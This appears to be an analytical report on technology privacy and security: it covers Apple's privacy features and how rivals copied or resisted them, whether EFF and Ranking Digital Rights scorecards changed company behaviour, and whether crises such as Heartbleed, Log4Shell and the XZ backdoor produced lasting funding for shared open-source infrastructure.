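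Opponents reply that when police force the door of one house, every other house stays locked, but a company that can decrypt any customer's data must keep keys, or another way in, that would work on millions of accounts. Spies or criminals who broke into the company could use them too. The 2009 hack of Google's systems shows that this danger is realistic. Once the ability exists, other governments can also demand it, including those that jail their critics. Apple says it has never built such a back door and never will.

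Apple's withdrawal of the feature kept that promise, but it left British customers with less protection than customers elsewhere. The withdrawal could not have satisfied the original worldwide order, because Apple still lacked the keys of users in other countries. It comes much closer to satisfying an order limited to Britain, where Apple holds the keys for anyone without the feature. As of 21 November 2026, new users in Britain could not turn the feature on, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Existing users would eventually have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but Apple had not set a deadline.

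## Did Apple's privacy marketing change its competitors?

Apple has more to lose from a back door than most companies, because it sells phones partly on a promise of privacy. That promise may also put pressure on other companies, since a company that makes its money from devices can advertise how little it wants to know about its customers, and rivals that depend on advertising income must then match the protection or explain why they don't. Apple has made four large privacy changes since 2014. Google and Meta matched some of them, but Google did not bring to Android the one that most threatened advertising income.

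| Apple's move | Response | Gap | What the rival copied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default phone encryption, September 2014 | Google announces the same for Android; requires it on all new phones in 2019 | One day; five years | The substance, slowly |
| App privacy labels, December 2020 | Google Play's data safety section, April 2022 | 16 months | The format |
| App Tracking Transparency, April 2021 | Meta objects; Google adds no such prompt to Android | | Nothing (resisted) |
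| Private Cloud Compute, June 2024 | Meta's Private Processing, April 2025; Google's Private AI Compute, November 2025 | 10 and 17 months | The substance, in outline |

### From a letter to a slogan

In September 2014 Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, published an open letter on privacy. "Our business model is very straightforward: We sell great products," he wrote, in the extract in iMore's *Tim Cook posts open letter on privacy*. He contrasted this with free online services, whose users, he said, had begun to realise that they were the product. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *Tim Cook*, put this more bluntly in a headline: "Apple sells security. Google sells you."

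Apple also needed to repair its reputation. Snowden's leaks had raised suspicions about its servers, and a few weeks before the letter, thieves had posted private photos taken from celebrities' iCloud accounts.

Cook was still making the same argument a year later, though Fortune (2015) noted that Apple nevertheless ran its own advertising network, iAd. In 2019 Apple turned the argument into a slogan, "Privacy. That's iPhone", for television adverts and billboards. Google makes most of its money from advertising, so it could not copy the slogan convincingly, but it could copy individual features.

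### A day to announce, years to deliver

An encrypted phone keeps its contents scrambled until someone enters the passcode. Before September 2014, police with a warrant could send a locked iPhone to Apple, which could extract some of its data. In iOS 8, Apple tied the encryption to the owner's passcode, which Apple does not know. Apple said in a statement quoted in Time's *Apple* (2014) that complying with such warrants was now "not technically feasible". The change did not cover data backed up to iCloud.

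Google announced the next day that the coming version of Android would encrypt phones by default. Android had offered encryption as an option since 2011, but most owners did not know it existed or how to turn it on, according to Silicon Republic's *Google joins Apple in having phone data encryption as default* (2014). New America treats the announcement as an example of companies racing each other. As with Viber and WhatsApp, competition may have influenced when Google made the announcement more than it prompted the work itself.

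Default encryption was much slower to reach Android phones. Apple makes all iPhones and updates them directly, while companies other than Google make most Android phones. A press report quoted by MacDailyNews (2014), a site partial to Apple, predicted that it would take "probably years" before most Android devices had default encryption.

The prediction was right. In early 2015 Google stopped requiring other manufacturers to turn encryption on. A commenter at Schneier on Security (2015) mentioned that testers had noticed recent phones slowing down, and complained that Google had publicised the promise but not the change of plan. In October 2015 Google made encryption compulsory on new phones with fast enough processors. It extended the rule to all new phones in 2019, after its engineers designed an encryption method that ran quickly on cheap processors.

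Google did eventually copy the substance, but buyers of cheap Android phones got it about five years after Apple's customers. The two companies' announcements in September 2014 had made them look almost level.

### Labels that rely on the developer's word

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to state what data an app collects and why, on a label in the App Store. Google announced its version in May 2021 and began showing it in Google Play the following April. In both stores developers fill in the labels themselves, so if a torch app sends its users' location to an advertising company, its label is accurate only if the developer discloses this.

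Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, checked Apple's privacy labels against what apps did. They examined two versions of each of 1,759 apps from the British App Store, one from before the new rules and one updated since. They searched the code for known tracking software, then ran each app on an iPhone for 30 seconds and recorded what it sent. The labels were "sometimes inaccurate and misleading", especially in less popular apps. The traffic recordings probably missed some undeclared data collection, because each run was short and nobody touched the screen.

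Google therefore copied the label along with its main weakness. Developers did the work and bore the blame for mistakes, so the practice required little of Apple or Google, which may be why it spread quickly between their stores.

### The prompt that rivals resisted

App Tracking Transparency (ATT) required much more of other companies. Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a random code that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. If Ana looks at running shoes in a shopping app and then opens a news app, an advertising network that receives the code from both apps can show her the shoes again. Until 2021, this could happen unless she found the right setting and opted out.

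ATT reversed the default by requiring each app to show a standard prompt and get permission first. If Ana refuses, the app receives a string of zeros in place of the code. *Explaining App Tracking Transparency* (Rijo, 2026) describes two rules against workarounds: apps may not reward people for agreeing, or identify a phone by its other characteristics (fingerprinting). Apple announced ATT in June 2020, postponed it that September after developers and advertisers objected, and began enforcing it on 26 April 2021.

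Facebook, as Meta was then called, bought full-page newspaper adverts against Apple's plan, arguing that it would hurt small businesses. It still had to comply to stay on the iPhone. *Revenue Attribution on iOS 14 using Conversion Values in F2P Games* (2021) quotes the company telling investors that its revenue would have grown that quarter without Apple's changes. Facebook later estimated the cost for 2022 at $10 billion, a figure cited in Kesler's *Digital Platforms Implement Privacy Centric Policies* (2022). Google's parent company reported only "a modest impact on YouTube revenues".

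Google did not bring the prompt to Android. It let users delete their advertising identifier, but apps could still use the identifier of anyone who didn't. In February 2022, Google announced a plan for less intrusive advertising on Android, which it abandoned in October 2025.

ATT's spread on the iPhone is poor evidence that marketing changed Apple's competitors. Apple controlled access to iPhone users, and Meta complied because it had no other way to reach them.

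### What happened to tracking and to income

Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, analysed billions of ad displays in 19 countries. In the United States, the trackable share of advertising traffic on Apple devices fell from 73% to 18%. Advertisers paid 51% more for trackable users than for untrackable ones. If an ad shown to an untrackable user sells for $1, the average price across both groups falls by about a fifth, from $1.37 to $1.09. Kraft and colleagues put the loss at 21% of publishers' ad revenue from Apple users. This estimate is calculated from prices and shares, and it overstates the loss if advertisers later paid more for untrackable users. Koschella runs an advertising technology company.

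Tracking continued under Apple's rules. Kollnig and colleagues confirmed that the rules blocked the identifier, but found that the average app contained almost as many tracking tools as before (3.6, down from 3.7). This count is only a rough measure of tracking, because the most common tool was Apple's own system for measuring adverts without identifying the user. More worryingly, some apps were using fingerprinting to create a shared replacement identifier, which Apple forbids.

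More people also agree to be tracked than at first. Early reports put the share who agreed at 11% to 15%, and the measurement firm Adjust put it at 38% in early 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication.

Facebook's warning about small businesses had some basis. In *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, Aridor, Che and colleagues (2025) studied more than 4,200 online retailers and found that those that depended heavily on Meta's adverts lost 8% to 40% of their revenue relative to less dependent ones, depending on the method of estimation. Smaller firms bore most of the loss. The retailers moved some of their advertising from Meta to Google, which may help explain why Google complained less.

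The wider predictions of ruin were wrong. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2023) compared the App Store with Google Play over the 18 months around the change, using Google Play to estimate what would have happened without it. Fewer new apps appeared on the App Store at first, but the number soon recovered, and users' ratings and reviews hardly changed. The comparison is imperfect because many developers sell in both stores, and a loss in one can affect their work for the other.

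### Whose interests did the prompt serve?

Few developers responded to Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT) by charging their users. Critics could suspect Apple of making adverts less profitable to encourage such charges, because it often takes a commission when people pay inside an app but generally gets no share of an app's advertising income. Reinhold Kesler's *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization* compared more than 580,000 Apple apps with apps on Google Play. According to PPC Land's summary of the July 2026 revision, ATT raised the share of apps with an upfront price by 0.071 percentage points, or about seven apps in every ten thousand.

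The criticism about Apple's own adverts is harder to answer. Apple sells personalised adverts in the App Store and in its News and Stocks apps, and for the first five months of ATT it did not ask users' permission for them. It then added a separate prompt with gentler wording. The prompt in other companies' apps showed a warning hand, used the word "track" and put the button to refuse first. Apple's own prompt put that button last, a contrast that the blogger Nick Heer, quoted in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026), calls "particularly damning".

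Apple replies that its adverts use only data from its own services and never the advertising identifier, so they involve no tracking between companies. A report it commissioned described as "speculative" the claims that billions of dollars had moved to Apple, and argued that Apple's search adverts were a small part of the market and had been growing before ATT (MacRumors' *Apple-Commissioned Report Says App Tracking Transparency Hasn't Significantly Benefitted Company* (2022)). The distinction between a company's own data and data pooled with others is real, but it favours companies that already hold a lot of data, and Apple wrote the definition of tracking that relies on it.

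Competition authorities have mostly agreed with critics of ATT's design, while accepting that Apple may protect its users. France fined Apple €150 million in March 2025, and Italy fined it €98.6 million that December. Both authorities objected that other companies had to ask users for consent twice, once under privacy law and once under Apple's rules. In October 2025, Apple had warned that lobbying might "force" it to withdraw ATT in Europe, according to MacRumors' *Apple Warns App Tracking Transparency Could Be Disabled in Europe* (2025).

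Apple kept ATT but agreed to change the prompt. Germany's competition authority closed its case in August 2026 after Apple promised to remove the hand symbol and the word "tracking", make the two prompts more alike and give developers up to 4,000 characters to make their case. *Apple must amend ATTF rules* (2026), a statement from the German advertising industry group ZAW, calls the decision a clear finding that Apple broke the law, but PPC Land reports that the case ended with no fine and no formal finding. In a statement carried by Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*, Apple says the old prompt was clear and that German data protection authorities agreed. Those authorities like ATT as a policy but don't think the law requires it.

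From iOS 27.2, Apple is making its redesigned tracking prompt compulsory for apps in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania, and optional in the rest of the EU (Rijo, 2026, *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one*). Apps will be able to ask again a year after a refusal. In Britain, app developers are seeking £2 billion from Apple in a case announced in September 2026. Apple says it is "bound by the exact same requirements as all developers" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *UK App Tracking Transparency Lawsuit*).

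Google's payments to Apple are also awkward for Apple's privacy brand. Google paid about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to US court documents, so Apple profits from the advertising business that Cook criticised. Cook defended the deal in 2018 by saying that Google's search engine was the best and pointing to the browser's protections against tracking. In September 2025, a US judge barred Google from making such deals exclusive but let the payments continue.

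### Private AI in the cloud

In 2024, Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. A server has to read a request to answer it, so the usual kind of end-to-end encryption can't hide the content from the server. Apple designed the servers to delete each request after answering it and to give its staff no way to see the contents. Before sending a request, the phone checks that the server is running software that Apple has published for outsiders to inspect.

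Meta announced a similar design for AI features in WhatsApp ten months later, and Google announced one for its Pixel phones and other products seven months after that. Both companies backed their privacy promises with secure hardware that a user's device can check before it sends data. Apple's example may have sped them up, but Meta also had a strong reason of its own. WhatsApp had promised users that Meta could not read their messages, and an ordinary AI service that summarised those messages would have broken that promise.

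### When a selling point spreads

Google and Meta copied Apple's privacy protections most fully where doing so cost them little advertising income. Google did not need to read the files on a locked phone to sell adverts, and Meta already had no access to the content of WhatsApp messages. Adopting App Tracking Transparency (ATT) would have reduced the data Google used for the advertising that paid for Android, so Google had good reason to leave privacy-minded customers to Apple and compete on things such as price.

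Apple had little reason to mind if rivals failed to match its privacy protections, because a selling point is most valuable while rivals lack it. Let's Encrypt and the Signal developers, by contrast, wanted others to adopt their work and gave it away. Marketing also puts pressure on rivals mainly over what customers can see. In 2014, shoppers could easily read that Android would encrypt phones by default, but a year later few would have known to ask whether a particular cheap phone did.

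## Do public scorecards change what companies do?

Public scorecards, which rate named companies against fixed criteria, seem to have hurried late adopters towards practices that most of their rivals already had. They have been less reliable at getting large companies to do something new. They can also make hidden differences between companies easier to see. Few people choosing a phone company will read its rules on police requests, but anyone can understand a row of empty stars beside its name. New America calls scorecards perhaps the most consistently successful tactic campaigners have used, but that is a stronger claim than the record supports, and New America is affiliated with one of the scorecards.

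### How "Who Has Your Back" worked

EFF launched its best-known scorecard in April 2011 as a petition with a chart attached. The petition asked twelve companies to tell users about government demands for their data, publish figures on the demands, and defend users' privacy in court and in Congress. No company had four full stars at launch. EFF's *Who Has Your Back?* (2011) called the exercise "a race to the top" and invited companies to write in when they improved.

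Later editions followed a regular cycle:

1. EFF chose five or six criteria, most of which a company could meet by changing its own policy.
2. It read each company's public documents, told the company what it had found and gave it a chance to point to better policies.
3. It published a chart of stars, with the reasons for each company's score.
4. In the next edition, it raised the standard or replaced criteria that nearly everyone met.

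EFF's *Who Has Your Back?* (2017) also used only criteria that at least one technology company already met, so no company could call them impossible. It ignored private assurances because a company can quietly drop an internal policy, while outsiders can notice a change to a published one. Rivals can also copy a published policy.

EFF raised its standard for the star it awarded companies for telling users about government demands. In 2011 a company needed only to state that it told users. By 2015 it had to promise to tell them before handing over their data, or afterwards if a gag order or an emergency prevented that. EFF's *Who Has Your Back?* (2015) notes that companies had more than a year's warning because the larger ones would need to change their systems.

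The star for fighting in court worked less well because a company could not earn it just by deciding to. Cardozo, Cohn and colleagues (2014) told readers of *Who Has Your Back?* not to hold a missing star against a company, because some companies had never received an improper demand and others were under gag orders. Yahoo had fought a long case in the secret surveillance court but went without the star for years because it could not disclose the case. EFF had dropped this star by 2015.

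| Edition | Companies | Criteria | Companies with every available star |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011, at launch | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| 2013 | 18 | 6 | 2 |
| 2014 | 26 | 6 | 9 |
| 2015 | 24 | 5 | 9 |
| 2017 | 26 | 5 | 9 |
| 2019 | 16 | 6 | 1 |

The 2019 figure is not comparable with the earlier ones, because EFF's *Who Has Your Back?* (2018) had switched from covering demands for data to covering demands that platforms remove posts.

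The number of companies with full marks stayed at nine from 2014 to 2017, but the companies themselves changed a lot. Only Dropbox, the phone company CREDO Mobile and the Californian internet provider Sonic had full marks in all three editions from that period. Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft all had the full six stars in 2014, but none had full marks in 2017.

### Apple, Amazon and AT&T

| Company | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2017 |
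| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Amazon | | 2 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| AT&T | | 2 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

Apple earned one star in each of the first three editions and all six in the fourth. It lost a star in 2017 under a new EFF criterion because it had not called for changes to the law behind much of the National Security Agency's internet surveillance.

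AT&T's score fell between 2014 and 2015 even though its policies improved. It had begun to require a warrant before handing over stored messages, but by 2015 EFF gave only one star for that practice, transparency reports and published guidelines for police combined. AT&T did all three but had adopted none of the newer practices that EFF was asking for. Star counts from different years are therefore a poor measure of whether a company's policies improved.

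Amazon offers some of the best evidence that the scorecard had an effect. In 2014 EFF lawyer Nate Cardozo and colleagues criticised the company for staying largely silent while its rivals responded to the Snowden leaks. Amazon released its first transparency report a few days before the 2015 scorecard came out. Cardozo told the Daily Dot that many companies had changed their policies over the previous couple of months to meet the new standards, and that Amazon stood out. Amazon's progress then stalled, and in 2017 it still did not clearly promise to tell users about a government demand once a gag order had expired.

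### Would companies have improved anyway?

The number of companies with full marks rose from two in the 2013 edition to nine in the 2014 edition, and Snowden's leaks began between the two. Cardozo and colleagues themselves thought the improvements were probably a reaction to the leaks. Apple's record also suggests this, because three years of poor scores had not been enough to make it improve.

Companies had made some progress before the leaks. Facebook went from one star in 2011 to three in 2013, and EFF reported a "dramatic increase" that year in companies publishing their guidelines for police. But Google and Twitter had already set an example on several of these practices, so the scorecard may not have caused all of this progress.

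Transparency reports allow a rough comparison with companies that EFF did not rate. EFF found that 20 companies in the 2014 edition of its scorecard published such reports, up from seven the year before. Some of that increase came from adding companies to the list, but among the 18 that appeared in both editions, the number still rose from seven to 15. Over roughly the same period, about 22 companies across the industry published their first report, and only eight of them had been in the 2013 edition. Most of these companies therefore began reporting without ever having received a bad score from EFF.

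The next year offers better evidence that the scorecard had an effect, because the first shock of the leaks had passed. Six organisations in the 2014 edition had no transparency report. Four of them (Adobe, Amazon, Snapchat and Wikimedia) had published one by the 2015 edition, which did not include the other two, Foursquare and Myspace. Snapchat, which had earned only one star on its first appearance, had also started to require a warrant. The four were holdouts by 2014, so journalists or customers might have pressed them without EFF's help, but a public list of organisations without reports must have made that easier.

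EFF had less success with some of the biggest companies when it asked for something newer. In 2015, 15 of 24 companies, including Apple and Facebook, met its tougher rule on notifying users. Google and Twitter did not, despite what EFF described as more than a year of urging. WhatsApp had a year's notice that EFF would rate it but earned only one star, for a position its parent company had taken.

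EFF's choice of criteria also makes its influence look larger than it was. A practice that one company has already adopted, and that campaigners consider realistic for the rest, would probably spread to some extent without a scorecard. When companies later earn more stars, nobody can tell how many they would have earned anyway.

### Rating encryption

In November 2013, in response to the Snowden leaks, EFF began a second chart, the *Encrypt The Web Report*, which covered 18 companies and five measures. Three were HTTPS, HSTS (which makes browsers keep using HTTPS), and encryption between data centres. The other two were forward secrecy, which prevents someone who steals a company's key from unlocking old recorded traffic, and STARTTLS, which encrypts email as it travels between providers.

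EFF updated the chart as companies sent in news, and eight companies eventually earned ticks for all five measures. Twitter got its last tick in March 2014, when it began using STARTTLS for the emails it sent to users. Microsoft promised several changes in December 2013 and had made some of them by July 2014.

EFF gave ticks for "concrete plans" as well as for protections already in place. Yahoo reached all five ticks in April 2014 while the chart still listed HSTS, and HTTPS for all its services, as planned for later that year. Giving credit for plans may have encouraged companies to commit to them publicly.

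EFF's Secure Messaging Scorecard of 2014 gave messaging apps ticks on seven points, such as whether the provider could read messages and whether anyone had recently audited the code. Critics objected that an app could collect ticks and still have a weak design, and that readers took a high score as a recommendation. EFF eventually withdrew the scorecard. A missing transparency report is easy to verify, but a tick for an audit reveals little about how good the audit was. It also reveals little about whether the app suits a particular person, since a journalist hiding a source may need different protections from a teenager avoiding a former partner.

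EFF's latest encryption campaign makes requests and gives no scores. "Encrypt It Already", launched in January 2026, asked Apple, Bluesky, Google, Meta, Ring and Telegram to deliver end-to-end encryption they had promised, turn on by default the encryption they already offered, or build encryption features they lacked (EFF, 2026). Its website directs customers to the companies' own feature-request forms.

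Encrypted texting between iPhones and Android phones, one of the campaign's aims, became available in May. But that work had started well before January, so the campaign probably had little effect on it. Meta, however, dropped encryption from Instagram that same month.

### A larger index, and two readings of it

The project Ranking Digital Rights rates large technology companies on human rights. Its *2025 RDR Index* (2025) covers 43 services run by 14 platform companies, and scores more than 300 aspects of their policies on corporate governance, free expression and privacy. No company scored above 50%.

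Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025) shows that ten of the thirteen companies also in the 2022 edition improved, while Apple, X and the Russian company VK declined. Yet Ranking Digital Rights titled its press release *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech* (2025).

| Company | Change in score, 2022 to 2025 (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Baidu | +4.43 |
| Amazon | +1.17 |
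| Meta | +0.90 |
| Apple | −0.27 |
| VK | −2.08 |
| X | −14.62 |

Most companies improved, but by so little that it is also fair to say the industry is stagnating. At Amazon's pace, a gain of ten points would take about 25 years. Microsoft took first place with the same 50% it had in 2022, because X had fallen from first to seventh. With more than 300 items on the scorecard, a company can also gain a point by clarifying a few policies, without changing anything a user would notice.

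The biggest gains seem to have had causes other than the index. Alibaba improved most, from a low starting point, but Ranking Digital Rights attributes its progress, and that of Baidu and Tencent, to a Chinese government crackdown on technology companies and pressure from international investors. The three companies disclosed more about how they oversee privacy and human rights, but still nothing about government demands for user data.

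X's fall was the largest in the index's history. Twitter had led the ranking just before Elon Musk bought it, took it private and eliminated its human rights team. Its good score did not prevent these changes. The index stopped counting new documents in August 2024, a month before X resumed its transparency reports, so it did not count them.

A detailed index can also contain mistakes that are hard for readers to spot. The 2025 edition credits Meta with turning on end-to-end encryption by default in Instagram chats, but encryption there was only ever optional.

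### What happens when researchers have a comparison group

Environmental ratings provide better evidence, because researchers can measure pollution and compare rated and unrated companies. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied ratings meant to guide socially responsible investors. They expected companies with poor ratings to respond most strongly, especially where improvement was cheap or the benefits were large.

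The poorly rated companies later cut their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none, according to Chicago Booth Review's *One way to tame polluters* (2015). This is stronger evidence than earning more stars would be, because a company can't lower its emissions by rewording a policy. But the ratings weren't random, so something else may explain the larger cuts. Heavy polluters may have had more easy cuts to make, and regulators may have been pressing them at the same time.

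Snapchat and Amazon fit this pattern quite well. Both started near the bottom, and a transparency report costs a large company little. Chicago Booth Review also describes research suggesting that rating one company can influence others. If so, some of the unrated companies that began publishing transparency reports in 2013 and 2014 may have been reacting to EFF's ratings of their rivals, in which case the comparison above understates the scorecard's effect.

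Scorecards seem less likely to lead companies to make expensive changes. The study *Board reform versus profits* argues that companies give public ratings of their governance lower priority than their established profit goals. Meta's scores in the 2025 index are consistent with this. Its overall score rose slightly, but it became less open about targeted advertising, which brings in most of its revenue.

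Ratings may also measure the wrong thing. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2007), in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, tested the environmental scores of KLD, a firm that rates companies for investors. KLD lists "concerns" and "strengths" separately. Companies with more concerns later had slightly more pollution and more violations of environmental rules, but the strengths did not accurately predict either. EFF's stars resemble the strengths because they reward good policies and do not record what went wrong.

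### Good scores without much change

A company can sometimes earn a star just by making a statement. In 2015 EFF gave one to any company that disclosed how long it kept users' data, even if it kept the data forever. In 2019 it gave one for supporting the Santa Clara Principles on content moderation, which call for notice to users, a way to appeal and published figures. *Who Has Your Back?* (Crocker, Gebhart and colleagues, 2019) found that 12 of 16 platforms endorsed the principles, but only four promised users adequate notice and only Reddit published the number of appeals it received. The report stated openly that this star required support, not compliance, but someone who looked only at the chart could easily miss that.

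A company can also score badly while protecting its users well. WhatsApp had one of the lowest scores in 2017, a year after it finished rolling out end-to-end encryption to more than a billion people. The scorecard covered only policies on government demands, so the encryption didn't count. That was a reasonable limit, but the encryption did far more for WhatsApp's users than a few more promises would have.

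Scorecards also depend on someone continuing to produce them. EFF published its last edition on government demands for data in 2017, and apparently its last edition of any kind in 2019. Twitter had earned full marks in 2013 and 2014, but when it stopped publishing transparency reports in 2022, EFF had no current rating to lower. Ranking Digital Rights recorded the change but didn't publish its next full index until 2025.

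Large telecoms companies have been the hardest to influence. In 2017 EFF gave AT&T, Comcast, T-Mobile and Verizon one star each, the lowest scores of the 26 companies it rated. Verizon and Comcast had no stars in 2011, but by 2017 all four companies met the scorecard's standards for publishing transparency reports and requiring warrants for the content of messages. They went no further than these practices, which every other company on the list already followed.

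Running a network didn't prevent them from going further, since Sonic runs one too and earned every star for five years in a row. But many American homes have only one or two fast internet providers to choose from, and a customer who can't switch has little use for a scorecard.

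## Do security crises bring lasting investment in shared infrastructure?

Major security failures have repeatedly led technology companies to help pay for software they all use. The organisations they set up have tended to last, but the sums have been modest, and it's often unclear how much of the promised money the companies paid.

After the Snowden disclosures, by contrast, each company encrypted its own services, which protected its users and reputation regardless of what its rivals did. A company that pays to repair shared software helps its rivals as much as itself, so it has a reason to wait for one of them to pay.

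Much of this shared infrastructure is open-source software, which anyone may use and change for free. Its maintainers, the people who look after it, are often unpaid volunteers. Let's Encrypt is a similar shared service, but it has paid staff.

### Why companies wait for each other

Suppose eight companies use the same free software, and fixing a weakness in it costs 10. The fix is worth 3 to each company, or 24 in total, so together they would gain 14. But a company that paid for the whole fix itself would lose 7.

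If all eight companies split the cost equally, each pays 1.25 for a benefit of 3, a net gain of 1.75. A company that pays nothing while the other seven pay gains the full 3. But if every company waits for the others to pay, nobody fixes the software. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

A crisis can make companies more willing to pay for a fix by raising the losses they expect without it. If each company values the fix at 6 after a wave of break-ins, a company paying alone still loses 4, but two companies splitting the bill gain 1 each. Before the crisis, at least four companies would have had to split the bill to avoid losing money, and it is harder to get four companies to agree than two.

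Publicity also gives contributing companies a benefit that the others don't get. If the reputation gained from appearing on a public list of contributors is worth 2 to a company, the company gains by paying its 1.25 even when the others would have covered the cost without it. But this benefit fades with the news coverage, while software needs upkeep every year. Companies are therefore likely to join quickly after a crisis, but keeping them paying is likely to be harder.

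### Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that many web servers used for HTTPS. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2014) traces it to a single missing check. Two computers with an encrypted connection can exchange "heartbeat" messages to confirm that both are still there:

1. One computer sends a short piece of data and states how long it is.
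2. The server stores the data in its memory.
3. The server reads the stated length from that spot in memory and sends it back.

OpenSSL did not check that the stated length matched the data. An attacker could send one character, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was next to that character in the server's memory, which might include the site's private key. Netcraft's *Half a million widely trusted websites vulnerable to Heartbleed bug* warned that someone with the key could impersonate the site or decrypt its traffic.

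Netcraft estimated that the flaw affected about 17% of the encrypted web servers that used certificates from trusted authorities. Only recent versions of OpenSSL had the flaw, and many sites had installed them because security specialists were urging everyone to move to newer forms of encryption. Sites still running older versions were unaffected, even if their owners had simply neglected to update them.

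Only one developer worked on OpenSSL full time, although some of the world's richest companies relied on it. Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014) lists a lack of resources among many possible reasons for the Heartbleed flaw. OpenSSL had hardly any reviewers, though more reviewers might still have missed such a small mistake.

Seventeen days after the disclosure, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, announced a shared fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative. The foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response* (2014) lists twelve companies as founding backers, including Amazon's cloud business AWS, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Adobe, Bloomberg, HP, Huawei and Salesforce joined in May. Hitachi and NEC joined in August, according to the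 foundation's *Core Infrastructure Initiative Adds New Members* (2014).

The founders were keen to publicize their support. Cisco published a blog post the next day saying it was "proud to be a founding supporter" and recalling its earlier contributions to OpenSSL. Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's director, said, "Sometimes it takes a crisis to do the right thing" (Internet News, *Linux Foundation Comes to the #Heartbleed Rescue*, 2014).

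By the end of May the fund had reached $5.4 million, or roughly $300,000 per company. That is about what it costs Google or Microsoft to employ one experienced engineer for a year. The Linux Foundation (2014) announced that the first money would go to OpenSSL, to OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote servers, and to the Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks in step. It also arranged a security audit of OpenSSL. OpenSSH and the Network Time Protocol had no part in Heartbleed, so the companies were paying for more than repairs to OpenSSL.

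After about six years under its own name, the initiative was merged with a similar group by the Linux Foundation in 2020 to form the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), with founding members including Microsoft, Google, IBM and JPMorgan, according to TechRadar's *Open source software should soon be more secure than ever*. OpenSSF was still announcing new members in November 2026 (OpenSSF, 2026).

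### Log4Shell and the $150 million plan

In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free library that programs use to record events. An attacker could type a specially written line into a login box, for example. When the server recorded the line, Log4j could treat part of it as an instruction to fetch and run the attacker's code.

The White House called a meeting about open-source security the next month. At a second meeting in May 2022, more than 90 executives from 37 companies met officials to agree on a ten-point plan (Linux Foundation, 2022). OpenSSF's general manager estimated that the plan would cost $150 million over its first two years. Companies pledged $30 million, a fifth of that (Dark Reading, *Open Source Security Gets $30M Boost From Industry Heavy Hitters*).

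Tech Newsday's *Open-source software community releases plan to boost application security* (2022) lists Amazon, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware as the funders. Most of the 37 companies are not on that list, much as the free-rider example would predict, although some may have contributed staff or paid later.

It is unclear how much of the $30 million the companies paid. The best available comparison is Alpha-Omega, a fund within the Linux Foundation that AWS, Google and Microsoft began backing in the same year. By March 2026 it had made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). That is about $5 million a year, compared with the plan's $75 million. Companies could also fund the plan's aims in other ways, so the total may be much higher.

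Companies spent much more on work they controlled. *10-Point Open Source and Software Supply Chain Security Mobilization Plan Released* mentions an informal poll in which OpenSSF's supporters reported spending over $110 million on open-source security and employing nearly a hundred people to work on it full time. A company with its own team can choose the software its products need most, while a shared fund may choose differently.

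### Two scares that raised little money

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, and found that someone had hidden a back door in it.

A volunteer named Lasse Collin had maintained XZ largely alone. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years sending him useful changes, while other accounts complained that he was slow and pressed him to share control. He eventually did, and Jia Tan used that control to release the altered versions.

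Heartbleed was an accident, but this attacker took advantage of the shortage of help. An audit might have missed the back door, because Jia Tan added it after years of honest work. A second maintainer whom Collin already knew and trusted would probably have been better protection, but that is harder for a fund to supply than an audit. No shared fund on the scale of 2014 or 2022 seems to have followed. Freund found the back door before it reached most servers, so few companies had losses that would push them to pay for one.

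The next scare concerned the CVE programme, which gives each publicly known security flaw a reference number so that a hospital, a software maker and a security firm know they are discussing the same one. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the programme with US government money. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day. CISA extended it for 11 months at the last moment.

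Security companies worldwide rely on these numbers, but the government that was already paying for the programme was the one that rescued it. Some members of the programme's board announced a new foundation to make it less dependent on one funder. While one funder covers the whole cost, nobody else has a reason to contribute, and there may be no replacement ready if that funder stops. The catalogue is also growing faster. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* cites a count of 88,601 new entries by 29 October 2026, up 125% from the same date a year earlier.

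### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

AI has also greatly increased the number of reports maintainers receive. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, writes that monthly reports and enquiries to OpenSSL's security team rose from about nine to about 70. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were using the same AI tools to find the same flaws. Maintainers can't just discard the reports, because many are now correct, unlike most of those that led curl to end its bounty.

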